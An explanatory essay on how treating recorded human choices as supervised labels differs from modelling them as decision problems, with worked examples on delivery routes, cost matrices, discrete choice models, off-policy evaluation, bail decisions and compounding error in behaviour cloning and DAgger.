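# Supervised learning and goal-directed decisions: what is lost when choices are treated as labels

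## Two descriptions of the same behaviour: labelled examples and decision problems

In supervised learning, a branch of machine learning, a program learns from examples that pair an input with a correct output, such as a photograph with the name of the object in it. In reinforcement learning, another branch, a program learns to act by trying actions and receiving a numerical score for the results. Both are relevant when engineers want a machine to do what a person does, such as drive a car. A log of people's decisions can supply the examples for supervised learning, with each decision as the output to predict. But people also made those decisions in sequence, for a purpose, and could have chosen differently, and the mathematics of sequential decisions has terms for all three facts.

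A car on a highway has drifted close to the right edge of its lane. The driver turns the steering wheel a few degrees to the left, and a computer in the car stores the car's position and the driver's action.

### The turn as a label

In the supervised account, the stored position is an input x and the driver's action is its label y, the recorded output that the learner trains to predict. Barto and Dietterich (2004), in *Reinforcement Learning and its Relationship to Supervised Learning*, describe inputs as coming from a fixed probability distribution D(x). Each input then receives a label from either a fixed function or a noisy process, such as a human judge who sometimes makes errors. The learner sees a finite number of pairs (x, y) and must predict the labels of new inputs from the same D(x).

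A loss function turns a prediction and the actual label into a number, which is smaller for better predictions. The learner aims to minimise the expected loss, which is the average loss over all inputs and labels, weighted by how often they occur. Hardt and Recht (2021) call this the risk in *Patterns, Predictions, and Actions*. Common inputs therefore affect the risk more than rare ones, and inputs that never occur don't affect it at all. Since nobody knows the true distribution, learning algorithms instead minimise the average loss on the training examples, usually with a penalty on complicated predictors, which can fit the noise.

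A predictor can output a probability for every possible label, p(y|x). The usual measure of its error is the log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the recorded label. Suppose the driving log contains 100 cases of a car in this same position, and the driver steered left in 90 of them and held straight in 10. A model that gives probability q to steering left has an average loss of −0.9 ln q − 0.1 ln(1 − q). This is lowest, at about 0.325, when q is 0.9. A more confident model with q = 0.99 has a higher loss, about 0.470, because it gives a probability of only 0.01 to holding straight, which drivers did in ten of the cases.

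The same thing happens with any number of labels. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025) review the mathematics of such measures in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*. For a "strictly proper" measure, such as log loss, the expected loss is lowest only when the predicted distribution equals the true distribution of y given x, for essentially every x that occurs. Minimising log loss is equivalent to maximum likelihood, the most common method of fitting probability models. So the ideal supervised model of these drivers reproduces their frequencies, giving 10% to holding straight even if the ten who did so were looking at their phones.

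Supervised learning can partly account for the stakes of a decision. Hardt and Recht describe a detection problem where a signal is present once in a million cases, a false alarm has a penalty of 100 and a correct detection has a reward of 1,000,000. The best rule declares a signal once the odds in its favour reach one to 10,000. But the designer has to specify these values, and a declaration has no effect on which case arrives next. When the label is a driver's action, an ordinary loss function measures only how far the prediction is from what the driver did.

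### The turn as a choice

The sequential account starts from a Markov decision process (MDP), a formal decision problem. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, use a version with a fixed number of decisions. It consists of:

- a set of states s, here the possible positions of the car;
- a set of actions a, here the ways of turning the wheel;
- transition probabilities P(s′|s, a), the chance that action a in state s leads to state s′;
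- a reward r(s, a), a number for each action in each state;
- a horizon H, the number of decisions in one episode.

"Markov" means that the next state depends on the past only through the current state and action. A policy, written π(a|s), gives the probability of each action in each state. The return is the sum of the rewards from one complete run of a policy, and its average over many runs measures how good the policy is. Regret is the difference between the expected return of a reference policy and that of the policy being judged. The reference may be the best possible policy or the expert's.

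The central quantity is the action value Q(s, a): the expected return from taking action a in state s and following a given policy afterwards. It obeys a recursion that bears the name of the mathematician Richard Bellman:

Qₜ(s, a) = r(s, a) + Σ P(s′|s, a) Σ π(a′|s′) Qₜ₊₁(s′, a′)

The subscript t counts decisions. The first sum runs over the possible next states s′, and the second over the actions a′ available in s′. The value of an action is its immediate reward plus the average value of what follows, weighted by how likely each next state is and how likely the policy is to take each action in it. Q is zero after the last decision. To find the best policy, one replaces the second sum with the highest value of Qₜ₊₁(s′, a′) over the available actions, then picks the action with the largest Q in each state.

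One solves the equation backwards from the final decision. This works because the remainder of an optimal plan, from any point on, is itself optimal. In Hardt and Recht's analogy, if the best route from Seattle to Los Angeles passes through San Francisco, the part after San Francisco is the best route from there to Los Angeles. With S states and A actions, each backward step takes on the order of S²A operations, which is feasible only for small problems.

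Suppose, as a made-up example, that a car has two decisions left. Each decision made on the road earns a reward of 1, less 0.1 for discomfort if the car steers, and a car that leaves the road earns nothing more. At the edge of the lane, holding straight takes the car off the road with probability 0.5 and otherwise keeps it at the edge, while steering left returns it to the centre. At the last decision, the best choice for any car still on the road is to hold straight, for a reward of 1. One decision earlier, at the edge, holding straight is therefore worth 1 + 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 1.5. Steering left is worth 0.9 + 1 = 1.9, so it is the better choice despite its lower immediate reward.

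A policy that steers left 90% of the time at this point, as the drivers do, and then chooses well has an expected return of 1.86, a regret of 0.04 against the best policy. A policy that steers left 99% of the time has a regret of only 0.004, although its log loss is higher. If the road ices over, so that steering left causes a skid off the road six times in ten, the value of steering left drops to 0.9 + 0.4 × 1 = 1.3, and holding straight becomes the better action. Working this out requires no new recordings of drivers, but someone has to supply the skid probability.

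A policy π(a|s) and a predictor p(y|x) whose labels are actions are both conditional distributions over actions, so both can describe random choices, and they may assign identical probabilities. But a decision problem also includes rewards, a set of available actions and transition probabilities. From these one can work out which of two actions is better, and what to do instead if a reward changes, an action becomes unavailable or the transition probabilities change, as when a road freezes. From p(y|x) alone one can work out how often drivers in the log steered left, but not whether steering left was the better action.

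Behaviour cloning combines the two descriptions. It is supervised learning of a policy from the recorded states and actions of an expert, the person or program that produced the data. In the simplest form that Foster and colleagues describe, the learner receives complete episodes without the rewards and picks, from a set of candidate policies, the one that disagrees least often with the recorded actions. With log loss, it picks the one that makes those actions most probable. Training is entirely supervised, but Foster and colleagues judge the outcome by regret to the expert, using rewards that the learner never saw. They do not assume that the expert is optimal, so zero regret means only that the learned policy does as well as the expert. Low loss on the expert's states does not guarantee low regret, because a mistake by the learned policy changes the states it meets next.

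### Right answers and scores

A label is instructive feedback because it specifies an action to take, regardless of what the learner did or would have done. A reward is evaluative feedback. It scores the action the learner took but does not show whether another would have scored higher. A learner told "you should have steered left" can adjust at once, whereas one that receives a reward of 0.9 cannot tell whether that is good until it has something to compare it with.

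Barto and Dietterich illustrate this with a person looking for mobile phone reception in an unfamiliar place. Each reading of the signal indicator shows how good reception is where the person is standing, but not where it is best or even in which direction to walk, so the person has to move around. In the supervised version of the task, somebody would tell the person where reception is best in several example places, and the person would learn to generalise from those to new ones.

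A learner that receives evaluative feedback therefore faces a problem that ordinary supervised learning does not have. It must use the actions that have worked so far to score well, but it must also try others to find out whether they work better. Its choices also determine its data. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives this as a reason for unstable training, since the distribution of the data changes whenever the policy does. However, a learner that works from scores is not limited to its teacher's level of skill. Barto and Dietterich give the example of TD-Gammon, a backgammon program from the early 1990s that learned by reinforcement. Human experts changed how they played certain positions after it.

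### Converting one problem into the other

The choice of description matters because the two kinds of problem are not interchangeable. Barto and Dietterich argue that any supervised learning task can be converted into a reinforcement learning task, but not the reverse. The prediction becomes the action, and the reward is the loss with its sign reversed. They point out that nobody would normally want to make this conversion, because the learner would then receive scores instead of correct answers, which makes the problem harder.

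They find no general method for converting in the other direction, from reinforcement learning to supervised learning. Supervised learning aims to reconstruct the function that assigns labels to inputs, while reinforcement learning aims to find the option with the highest reward. A learner that has tried several options can fit a function to the rewards it received, which is an ordinary supervised task, but low average error is still the wrong target. A map of phone reception could be nearly right everywhere but put the peak in the wrong street. A caller would do better with a map that had wildly wrong signal strengths but put the peak in the right street. One remedy they discuss is to require the fitted function to rank the tried options correctly, but the resulting optimisation problem is no longer equivalent to supervised learning.

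A search for the best option must examine the inferior alternatives as well, because being the best is a relative property that no one can establish by inspecting one option alone. By contrast, someone looking for "Adam Smith" in a telephone directory can recognise the entry on sight, because having that name is an intrinsic property of the entry. A searcher who already knows the highest possible score can stop on reaching it, as a chess player can on finding a forced win. A learner with a good enough model can also examine an alternative by predicting its consequences, without trying it. Outside such cases, a learner cannot tell from the driving log which action was best, because each entry shows only one action.

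Barto and Dietterich add that, in a sequence of decisions, the next state and the reward do not show which action was correct. They also say that the states that matter are those the optimal policy would visit, and no fixed input distribution D(x) provides these in advance.

In *Relating Reinforcement Learning Performance to Classification Performance*, Langford and Zadrozny (2005) convert an episode of T decisions into T classification problems, each of which requires predicting one of a finite set of labels. The first problem is to predict the action that gives the highest expected return if an optimal policy takes over afterwards. Each later problem is the same, but starts after the earlier classifiers have acted. Langford and Zadrozny prove that the regret of the combined policy equals the sum of the classifiers' regrets, without assuming that the process is Markov or that the learner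 can observe the state.

The equivalence is real, but it depends on labels that only an optimal policy could provide. Langford and Zadrozny do not equate reinforcement learning with classification. They note that even a learner that accurately solves the right prediction problems must still work out which earlier actions were responsible for a later reward. Their result also does not explain how to construct the training sets. They suggest that a human who knows the best actions could supply the labels, though the work required would grow with the square of the number of decisions. The difficulty Barto and Dietterich describe therefore lies in making the labels rather than in learning from them.

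*The New Associationism* (2026), an essay on the lessons of deep learning, takes a similar view of conversions in general. It argues that the claim that a problem could be recast as supervised learning is weak and uninformative, and that the notable discovery of recent AI is that so many problems have a supervised form that is feasible in practice. Golowich, Moitra and Rohatgi (2024) proved one limit on this feasibility in *Exploration is Harder than Prediction*. They constructed a class of decision problems in which every observation corresponds to one hidden state, and showed that exploring such a problem takes provably more computation than the associated prediction task. They also showed that no efficient algorithm exists for learning to maximise reward, even with a ready-made solver for the prediction task. The first result depends on a standard cryptographic assumption, that certain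 patterns hidden in noisy data are hard to recover, and the problems are artificial. The results still rule out any general method for turning good prediction into good action with little extra computation.

Barto and Dietterich acknowledge that researchers do not fully agree on these distinctions, and that newer formulations and algorithms can blur some of them or make them irrelevant. One of their examples is temporal-difference learning, the family of methods behind TD-Gammon. It trains on states paired with estimates of their values, and many supervised algorithms can fit these pairs. But the learner computes the estimates from its own estimates for later states, rather than getting them from a teacher, and the states in the training data shift as its policy changes.

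## What a recorded choice omits: the goal, the alternatives and their costs

Behaviour cloning fits a model to an expert's recorded actions, and an invented example shows how much such a record can leave out. A delivery driver sets out from a depot every morning, to town A on half of the days and to town B on the other half. Two roads lead out of the depot, with these travel times in minutes:

| | To A | To B |
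|---|---|---|
| Left road | 10 | 30 |
| Right road | 30 | 10 |

The driver takes the left road to A and the right road to B, so every trip takes 10 minutes. A computer in the van logs the turns, and the delivery company uses the log to train a program to drive the van.

### When the log hides the destination

Suppose the log records only that the van was at the depot and which way it turned. The input is identical every day, but the label is "left" on half the days and "right" on the rest. Log loss is lowest when the predicted probabilities match these frequencies, so the best predictor gives each road 50%. That is exactly how often the driver takes each road, so more data would not improve the predictor.

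A van that draws its turns from this distribution takes the wrong road half of the time and averages 20 minutes, twice the driver's time. It is slower because its turns, unlike the driver's, don't depend on the destination. If the program goes left with probability q, its average time is 10q + 30(1 − q) on A days and 30q + 10(1 − q) on B days. The mean of these is 20 for any q, so a program that always goes left does no better than one that chooses at random.

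To match the driver, the program must be given the destination or infer it from other evidence, such as the driver's later turns. It cannot infer the destination from its own turn, because turning left at random does not make A more likely to be the destination.

### When a road slows down

Now suppose the log does include the destination. A cloned policy learns to go left for A and right for B, matches every recorded turn and takes 10 minutes per trip. Roadworks then increase the travel time to A by the left road to 50 minutes, a delay that never occurred in the log. Because the policy's only input is the destination, it still goes left. A planner with the new times compares 50 minutes by the left road with 30 by the right and goes right, which saves 20 minutes on every trip to A.

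Giving the cloned policy the current travel times as an extra input may not be enough. Throughout the log, the left road to A took 10 minutes, so the rules "go left if the destination is A" and "take the quicker road" both fit every example. They give different routes only after the roadworks begin, so the log doesn't determine which one a learner will adopt. A few recorded days with roadworks, on which the driver went right, would have ruled out the first rule. Supervised learning can produce a policy that responds to travel times, but only if the training data include examples that a policy ignoring travel times would get wrong.

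The planner needs up-to-date travel times, because with the old ones it would also go left. It also needs someone to specify that short trips are the goal. If the driver had actually been avoiding a toll on one of the roads, a planner that minimised travel time could make choices the driver never would.

### When errors differ in cost

With the original times, every wrong turn adds 20 minutes, so ranking programs by errors gives the same order as ranking them by minutes. But suppose some parcels have to catch a flight, and missing it counts as a loss of 1,000, while delaying any other parcel counts as a loss of 1. A program that takes the wrong road on 1% of trips, always with parcels that have a flight to catch, has an average loss of 10 per trip. A program that takes the wrong road on 10% of trips, always with ordinary parcels, has an average loss of 0.1, a hundredth as much, even though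 its accuracy is 90% rather than 99%.

Cost-sensitive learning deals with this by giving each kind of error its own price. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, starts from a matrix whose entry C(i, j) is the cost of acting as if class i were true when the true class is j. The best decision for an input x is the i that minimises the expected cost:

Σⱼ P(j|x) C(i, j)

The table of travel times is such a matrix, with roads as rows and destinations as columns. If a note from the dispatcher makes A 70% likely, the left road has an expected time of 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 30 = 16 minutes, against 24 for the right road. After the roadworks begin, the left row changes to 50 and 30 while the right row stays at 30 and 10, so the right road is quicker for either destination. In Elkan's terms, the left row dominates the right one because its travel time is higher in every column, and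 the optimal rule never chooses the dominating row. A planner should therefore turn right every day, even without information about where the parcels are going. This takes 20 minutes on average, compared with 30 for a program that keeps reproducing the driver's 50/50 split.

The best decision can also differ from the one that suits the most probable class. In Elkan's example, a bank earns 2% on a legitimate card payment and loses the whole amount of a fraudulent one. Refusing a fraudulent payment is worth $20, and refusing a legitimate one costs $20 in customer annoyance. With these figures, the bank should refuse a $1,000 payment once the probability of fraud exceeds about 3.8%, and a $100 payment once it exceeds about 15.5%, even though a payment at either threshold is probably legitimate.

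With two classes, and if correct decisions cost nothing, the rule is to predict "positive" when its probability exceeds the cost of a false positive divided by the summed costs of a false positive and a false negative. Software often uses a threshold of 0.5 instead, which is right only if both errors cost the same. *Post-tuning the decision threshold for cost-sensitive learning*, a tutorial for the Python library scikit-learn, uses a set of German loan applications in which accepting a bad customer costs five times as much as rejecting a good one. Under the rule, the lender would reject applicants whose probability of default exceeds one in six.

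Elkan had pointed out a mistake even in this small matrix. It assigns a cost of 1 to rejecting a good applicant and 0 to rejecting a bad one, although the bank has the same amount of money after any rejection. A consistent matrix would instead record the lost profit as a gain of 1 from approving a good applicant. The one-in-six threshold happens to stay the same after this correction, but totals computed from the original matrix are wrong.

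Engineers can account for costs before or after training. They commonly do it before, by changing the proportions of the classes in the training set, and Elkan proves the formula for doing so correctly. For example, to move a learner's probability threshold from its usual 1/2 to 1/6, they should give it one fifth as many negative examples. But Elkan finds that changing the proportions has little effect on standard Bayesian and decision-tree learners. Elkan recommends training on the data as they are, then computing decisions from the predicted probabilities and the costs. The predictor then doesn't need retraining if the costs change.

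This works because fraud and default are facts about the world. Once the bank knows the fact, the matrix gives the cost of every action the bank could have taken. A driver's turn is a choice, so a cost matrix over turns would penalize departing from what the driver did. On the first day of the roadworks, the "true class" for a trip to A would still be "left".

Labelling decisions as right or wrong after the event only partly solves the problem. *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (2026), a study of how to assess decision-making, argues that a list of correct choices is often impractical to assemble and that outcomes are a poor substitute. If a lorry overturns on the left road just after the driver sets out for A, the trip is slow, but turning left was still the right decision given what the driver knew.

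### Scoring options instead of labels

A standard classifier with several possible labels computes a score for each one and turns the scores into probabilities with the softmax function:

P(k|x) = exp(wₖ·x) / Σⱼ exp(wⱼ·x)

Here x describes the situation and wₖ is a list of weights used only for label k. "Left" and "right" are only names in this model. If a third road opens, the classifier has no weights for it and can get them only from recordings of people using it.

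The economist Daniel McFadden developed a model with almost the same formula and a different content. In the version that McFadden (1972), in *Conditional Logit Analysis of Qualitative Choice Behavior*, introduced, each option has its own description:

P(i|C) = exp(β·zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(β·zⱼ), with the sum over all options j in C

C is the set of options available on this occasion, zᵢ lists the attributes of option i, such as its travel time, and all options share the weights β. Suppose travel time is the only attribute, with a weight of −0.1 per minute. For a trip to A, the left road scores −1 and the right road −3, so the model gives the left road a probability of 0.88. If the left road slows to 50 minutes, its score falls to −5 and its probability to 0.12. If the left road closes, its term drops out of the sum and the right road gets a probability of 1. A new road that takes 20 minutes adds a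 term with a score of −2. With the original times, the three roads then have probabilities of 0.67 (left), 0.24 (new) and 0.09 (right), even though no recorded trip used the new road.

The formula follows from McFadden's theory of choice. According to the scientific background to the 2000 economics prize, which McFadden shared (Nobel Prize, 2018), psychologists had treated individual choice as random in itself. McFadden treated it as deterministic, with each person choosing the option that has the highest utility. Utility is the sum of a part that depends on recorded attributes and a part that the analyst cannot see. Choices look random only because of the unseen part, much as the delivery driver's turns look random to someone who does not know the destination. If the unseen parts are independent across options and follow the Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve with a longer tail on the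 right, the formula above gives the exact probability that option i has the highest utility.

Describing the options doesn't remove the need for varied data. The delivery driver always takes the quicker road, so the fit to the log keeps improving as the weight on time becomes more negative, and no finite value is best. In the limit, the model predicts the quicker road with certainty, which is also the correct prediction for the roadworks. But it gets this right because the analyst included travel time in the model and left out any preference for the left road on A days, although the log fits both explanations.

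Choices involving a new option are also hard to predict when the options' attributes don't fully explain what people choose. The manual of the statistics program Stata distinguishes variables that describe an option from those that describe the person choosing, such as age. A person's age is the same whichever road they take, so it can affect the choice only through a separate coefficient for each road, and each road usually has its own constant as well. Neither the coefficient nor the constant can be estimated from past choices for a road that nobody has used.

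The best-known objection to conditional logit is that it mishandles options that resemble each other. Suppose half of a town's commuters drive and half take a blue bus. The bus company then paints half of its buses red, and nobody cares about the colour. We would expect half of the commuters to keep driving and a quarter to take each colour of bus. But in the formula, the ratio between the probabilities of two options depends only on those options' attributes. The car and the blue bus were equally popular, so they must stay equally likely, and the red bus must match the blue one. The model therefore predicts a third for each, so a third of the drivers would switch to the bus. The economist Gérard Debreu raised this problem in 1960 against an earlier model. In the delivery example, listing the left road under two names would raise its total probability from 0.88 to 0.94.

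Economists call this property independence from irrelevant alternatives. *Quantal Choice Analysis* (McFadden, 1976) described it as "sometimes undesirable", and *A Conditional Probit Model for Qualitative Choice* (Wise and Hausman, 1978) called it quite unrealistic in many situations. It also makes the model convenient, because an analyst can calculate the probabilities for a smaller set of options from those for the full set.

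One remedy is the nested logit model, which groups similar options and allows their unseen utilities to be correlated. Bierlaire's lecture slides, *Nested logit*, apply it to the buses. In one common form of the model, a number λ between 0 and 1 measures how independent the group's unseen utilities are. If all the options are equally attractive, the two buses together have a share of 2^λ / (1 + 2^λ). This is two thirds when λ is 1, as in ordinary logit, and approaches one half as λ goes to 0. Wise and Hausman's probit model also allows correlation.

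All of these models need data that show which options people substitute for each other. Betancourt (2026), in *Discrete Choice Modeling*, points out that choices from a single fixed set of options cannot show this. If every commuter could always choose between a car, a blue bus and a red bus, their recorded choices are consistent with any answer about what red-bus riders would do without the red bus. To find out, an analyst needs records of choices made when the available options differed.

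### When only the chosen action has an outcome

So far the company has known the travel times of both roads. Suppose it now has to learn them from its log, which records how long each trip took but not how long the other road would have taken. Recommendation systems, advertising and medicine produce the same kind of data. Researchers treat each record as a context x, an action a and a reward r. The policy that chose the actions is called the logging policy, π₀(a|x), and the task is to estimate how well a new policy π would have done.

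Suppose that a dispatcher has been sending vans to A at random, by the left road with probability 0.8 and by the right road with probability 0.2. In ten trips, eight took the left road in 10 minutes and two took the right road in 30, for an average of 14 minutes. The company wants to know how long trips would take on average if it used each road half of the time. Inverse propensity scoring estimates this by weighting each logged outcome:

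V̂(π) = (1/n) Σ rᵢ × π(aᵢ|xᵢ) / π₀(aᵢ|xᵢ)

Each left-road trip gets a weight of 0.5/0.8 = 0.625, and each right-road trip gets a weight of 0.5/0.2 = 2.5. The estimate is (8 × 0.625 × 10 + 2 × 2.5 × 30) / 10 = 20 minutes, which is correct. The weights compensate for the dispatcher's habits by counting an action more heavily when the new policy would choose it more often than the logging policy did.

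The estimate is right on average across possible logs, but the estimate from a single log can be far off. For a policy that always takes the right road, the weights are 5 for right-road trips and 0 for the rest, and the two right-road trips in the log give the correct estimate of 30 minutes. If the log had happened to contain one such trip, the estimate would have been 15 minutes, and with three it would have been 45. A log of ten trips contains exactly two right-road trips only about 30% of the time. Over a sequence of decisions the weights multiply, so an episode of ten decisions with a weight of 2.5 each would have a weight of about 9,500.

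The method also requires overlap, meaning the logging policy must have some chance of taking every action the new policy might take. *Offline Contextual Bandits in the Presence of New Actions* (2026) states a stronger version, full support, under which π₀(a|x) is above zero for every action in every context. The expert driver's log lacks full support because the driver never takes the right road to A. *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation* (2026) notes that if the log contains only actions the new policy would never take, the estimate is zero. If the outcome is travel time, an estimate of zero minutes would make the worst road appear to be the fastest.

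An expert's skill can therefore make a log less informative. If a driver always picks the better road, the log has no evidence about the worse one. Sometimes picking the worse road at random makes it possible to evaluate both, provided that someone records the probabilities. A very small amount of randomness may not be enough. *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation* derives a probability above which trying an action is sure to give a more accurate estimate than never trying it. Below that probability, whether trying the action helps depends on the balance between the bias from leaving it out and the variance from its large weights.

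The main alternative is to train a supervised model to predict the reward from the context and the action, then use it to fill in the missing outcomes. The expert's log contains only 10-minute trips, so a model trained on it could easily predict 10 minutes for the right road to A as well. *On-Policy and Off-Policy Learning for Large Action Spaces* (2026) lists this kind of extrapolation among the main problems of learning from logs, along with missing actions and unstable weights. These problems get worse when a system chooses among thousands or millions of actions, such as when a shop recommends products.

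*Cross-Domain Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning for Contextual Bandits* (2026) concludes that the usual methods, including combinations of weighting and reward prediction, cannot evaluate new actions or actions that a fully deterministic logging policy never took. Information about these actions has to come from outside the log, for example from another company's trips or from attributes that a new road shares with known ones.

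### Bail decisions and selective labels

In some decisions, one of the options prevents anyone from seeing the outcome the decision-maker was trying to predict. When a judge in the United States decides whether to release a defendant before trial, the judge considers, among other things, whether the defendant would return to court. If the judge jails the defendant, nobody learns whether the defendant would have returned. Researchers call this the selective labels problem.

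Suppose judges release 80 of 100 defendants and 16 of the 80 fail to appear. The failure rate among released defendants is 20%, but for all 100 it could be anything from 16%, if every jailed defendant would have appeared, to 36%, if none would have. Applying a model's estimate from released defendants to everyone relies on the assumption that the judges' choices held no information about risk beyond what the data include. But a judge may have released someone because of a detail missing from the data, such as a supportive family in the courtroom.

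In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) examined records of 758,027 defendants arrested in New York City between 2008 and 2013. They trained an algorithm on released defendants to predict failure to appear from age, current charge and criminal record. Judges had released 48.5% of the defendants whom the algorithm placed in the riskiest 1%, and 56.3% of those released failed to appear. That finding doesn't depend on the missing outcomes of jailed defendants, since it concerns only people who were released.

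To compare the algorithm with judges, Kleinberg and colleagues used the near-random assignment of cases and the fact that some judges are more lenient than others. Suppose lenient judges release 90 of every 100 defendants and strict judges release 80. The algorithm can select the ten riskiest of the lenient judges' 90 released defendants for jail. The outcomes of the remaining 80 are all known, so their failures to appear can be compared with those of the 80 whom the strict judges released. The comparison is fair if both groups of judges received similar cases. This method can only test making lenient decisions stricter, because no one knows what jailed defendants would have done if released.

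The study's headline figures come from a broader simulation in which the algorithm ranks all defendants. The algorithm reduced crime, measured mainly by failure to appear, by up to 24.7% with no change in the jailing rate, or cut the jailing rate by up to 41.9% with no increase in crime. These figures depend on outcomes for defendants whom judges had jailed, which Kleinberg and colleagues estimated from released defendants with similar records. The results are therefore less reliable than the comparison between lenient and strict judges, and no court had tried the policy.

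The goal is uncertain too. Kleinberg and colleagues acknowledge that judges may care about violent crime, racial inequity or other things besides the outcome the algorithm predicts. A judge who releases a high-risk defendant may have misjudged the risk or may have been weighing something else, and the record of the decision is the same in either case. They checked some of these other aims and found that the simulated gains extended to violent crime and were possible alongside smaller racial disparities, but they could not check aims that the data did not record.

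Lending has the same problem because a bank sees repayments only from the applicants it approved. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) cites research showing that tests on approved applicants give biased estimates of how accurate and fair a lending algorithm is for all applicants. The problem can also carry over to the next model. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) studies a setting where a deployed model accepts everyone who scores above a threshold, and only their outcomes are available to train its replacement. The model may also change how people behave, so the next applicants can differ from the last.

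Recent work has concentrated on how much one can conclude without the missing outcomes. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) studies the trade-off between an algorithm's accuracy and its fairness. If judges saw more than the data include, the paper obtains only a range of possible answers, and only for particular measures of loss. A single answer requires assuming that the recorded features account for any link between the judge's decision and the outcome, and that every kind of defendant had some chance of release, which is the overlap condition again. The first assumption is harder to defend because the data do not include what a judge noticed but nobody recorded.

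In medicine, a treatment decision can prevent doctors from ever learning whether a patient with a brain injury would have recovered. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) tests prediction models separately on patients with known outcomes and on patients without them, for whom it uses experts' guesses about what would have happened. The guesses are imperfect, but if these patients were left out, the models would be tested only on cases that earlier treatment decisions had selected.

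A decision-maker can also choose to observe some of the missing outcomes. *Hidden Tails* (2026) considers the average loss in the worst cases, such as the most costly loans, and calculates the range of values that the observed outcomes allow. It then works out how much each additional outcome would narrow this range, so that an organisation can collect the ones that are worth most for their cost. For the delivery company, the obvious choice is to make one trip to A by the right road, on a day when a 20-minute delay would matter little.

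## How a copied policy's errors change the situations it meets

Supervised learning assumes a fixed input distribution, but a cloned policy's actions change the inputs it receives later. If a cloned driving policy steers wrongly in a turn, the car ends up in a different place, and the next input is the view of the road from there. By contrast, when a bank's fraud model misclassifies a payment, the error usually doesn't affect the next payment it receives.

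Suppose a careful driver always keeps the car within 20 centimetres of the centre of the lane. A log of this driving contains thousands of examples from near the centre and none from the edge. A policy cloned from the log steers slightly too little on a bend, and the car ends up 40 centimetres to the right of the centre. The log has no examples from that position, so the policy has to extrapolate. If it extrapolates badly, the car moves even further from the positions in the log. Distribution shift is the difference between the training inputs and the inputs the policy meets in use, and compounding error is the accumulation of mistakes that follows.

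*Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) traces the documentation of this problem to the beginnings of imitation learning, in a 1988 paper by Dean Pomerleau. His system, ALVINN, was a small neural network that steered a van at Carnegie Mellon University using images of the road. Pomerleau recognised that examples of accurate driving would not teach the network how to return to the centre of the road after a mistake. In later work, he shifted and rotated the camera images so that the van appeared to be off-centre. The driver had never made the corrections these images required, so he labelled them by calculating the steering direction that would bring the van back.

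### Why losses can grow with the square of the horizon

Suppose a cloned policy disagrees with a deterministic expert with probability ε at each step, measured in the states that the expert visits. An episode has H steps, and each step on which the car is not driving properly costs 1. In the worst case, the car never recovers from a mistake. The expected loss then follows in three steps:

1. Until its first mistake, the policy visits the same states as the expert, so the chance that the first mistake comes at any particular step is at most ε.
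2. A first mistake at step t spoils that step and all later ones, which is H − t + 1 steps.
3. Adding up over all possible values of t gives an expected loss of at most ε × (H + (H − 1) + … + 1) = εH(H + 1)/2.

With an error rate of 0.001 and 100 steps, the expected loss is 0.001 × 5,050, or about 5 steps. With 200 steps it is about 20, so doubling the horizon quadruples the loss. If the car instead loses one step per mistake and then returns to its course, the expected loss over 100 steps is 100 × 0.001 = 0.1 steps. The policy's accuracy on the expert's data is the same in both cases.

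Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give the bound in the slightly looser form εH², which Ross and Bagnell had proved a year earlier. They also cite an example where losses grow this way. A model predicts each item in a sequence from the previous one, using the correct previous item in training but its own output in use. For an error rate of 0.001 and 100 items, their formula for this example gives about 4.7 expected mistakes.

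Language models are in a similar position, because each token they write (a word or part of a word) becomes input for the next. If a model has a 1% chance of error at every token, independently of the others, the chance of at least one error in 200 tokens is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 0.87. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025) note in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* that some researchers have speculated that such errors fundamentally limit these models. The 0.87 figure does not measure how much harm an error does. A model may notice a wrong step in a calculation and correct it, or the wrong step may ruin everything that follows. Training on correct preceding tokens, known as teacher forcing, can also fail for a reason that does not involve accumulated errors.

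### DAgger: asking the expert about the learner's states

Ross and colleagues' remedy is to collect labels in the states that the learner reaches. Their algorithm, DAgger (short for "dataset aggregation"), works as follows:

1. The expert performs the task, and a supervised learner trains a first policy on the recorded states and actions.
2. The learned policy performs the task, and a computer records the states it visits.
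3. The expert states which action it would have taken in each of those states.
4. The learner adds these examples to all the earlier ones and trains a new policy on the whole collection.
5. After repeating steps 2 to 4 many times, the designer keeps the policy that does best in validation.

The expert may also take some of the actions in step 2, since early policies can waste time in states that a better policy would never reach.

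DAgger's guarantee depends on how well the expert could recover from a mistake. Let u be the largest expected extra cost of a single wrong action if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. Suppose the learned policy acts for some number of steps and then hands over to the expert. Delaying the handover by one step adds at most u to the expected cost, and only if the learned policy picks a different action from the expert at that step. Going from an episode controlled entirely by the expert to one controlled entirely by the learned policy takes H such delays, one for each step. If the two disagree with average probability ε per step, the total extra cost is at most uHε.

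Here ε is the error rate in the states the learner itself reaches. Behaviour cloning does not control this rate, because it trains only on the expert's states. Ross and colleagues prove that after a number of rounds roughly proportional to uH, at least one of DAgger's policies comes within a constant of this bound, with ε set to the loss of the best single policy on all the states collected. Their proof relies on a well-behaved loss function and on some policy in the class fitting the expert's answers in all those states, which may be harder than fitting the expert's usual route.

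If a mistake ruins only one step, u is 1 and the bound for the example above is 0.1. If a mistake can ruin the whole episode, u may be 100, and DAgger's bound is no better than the one for cloning, because an expert's advice on how to steer back doesn't help once the car has gone over a cliff.

Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on Super Tux Kart, a racing game, on a track that floats in space. A person demonstrated the steering, and a linear controller learned to choose a joystick position from a small version of the game image, five times per second. More laps by the human driver did not improve the cloned policy, because the laps were similar and did not show how to recover. DAgger added about 1,000 examples per round. With its policy, the kart almost never fell off the track after five rounds, and never did after 15. With an earlier interactive method, it still fell about twice per lap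 after 20 rounds.

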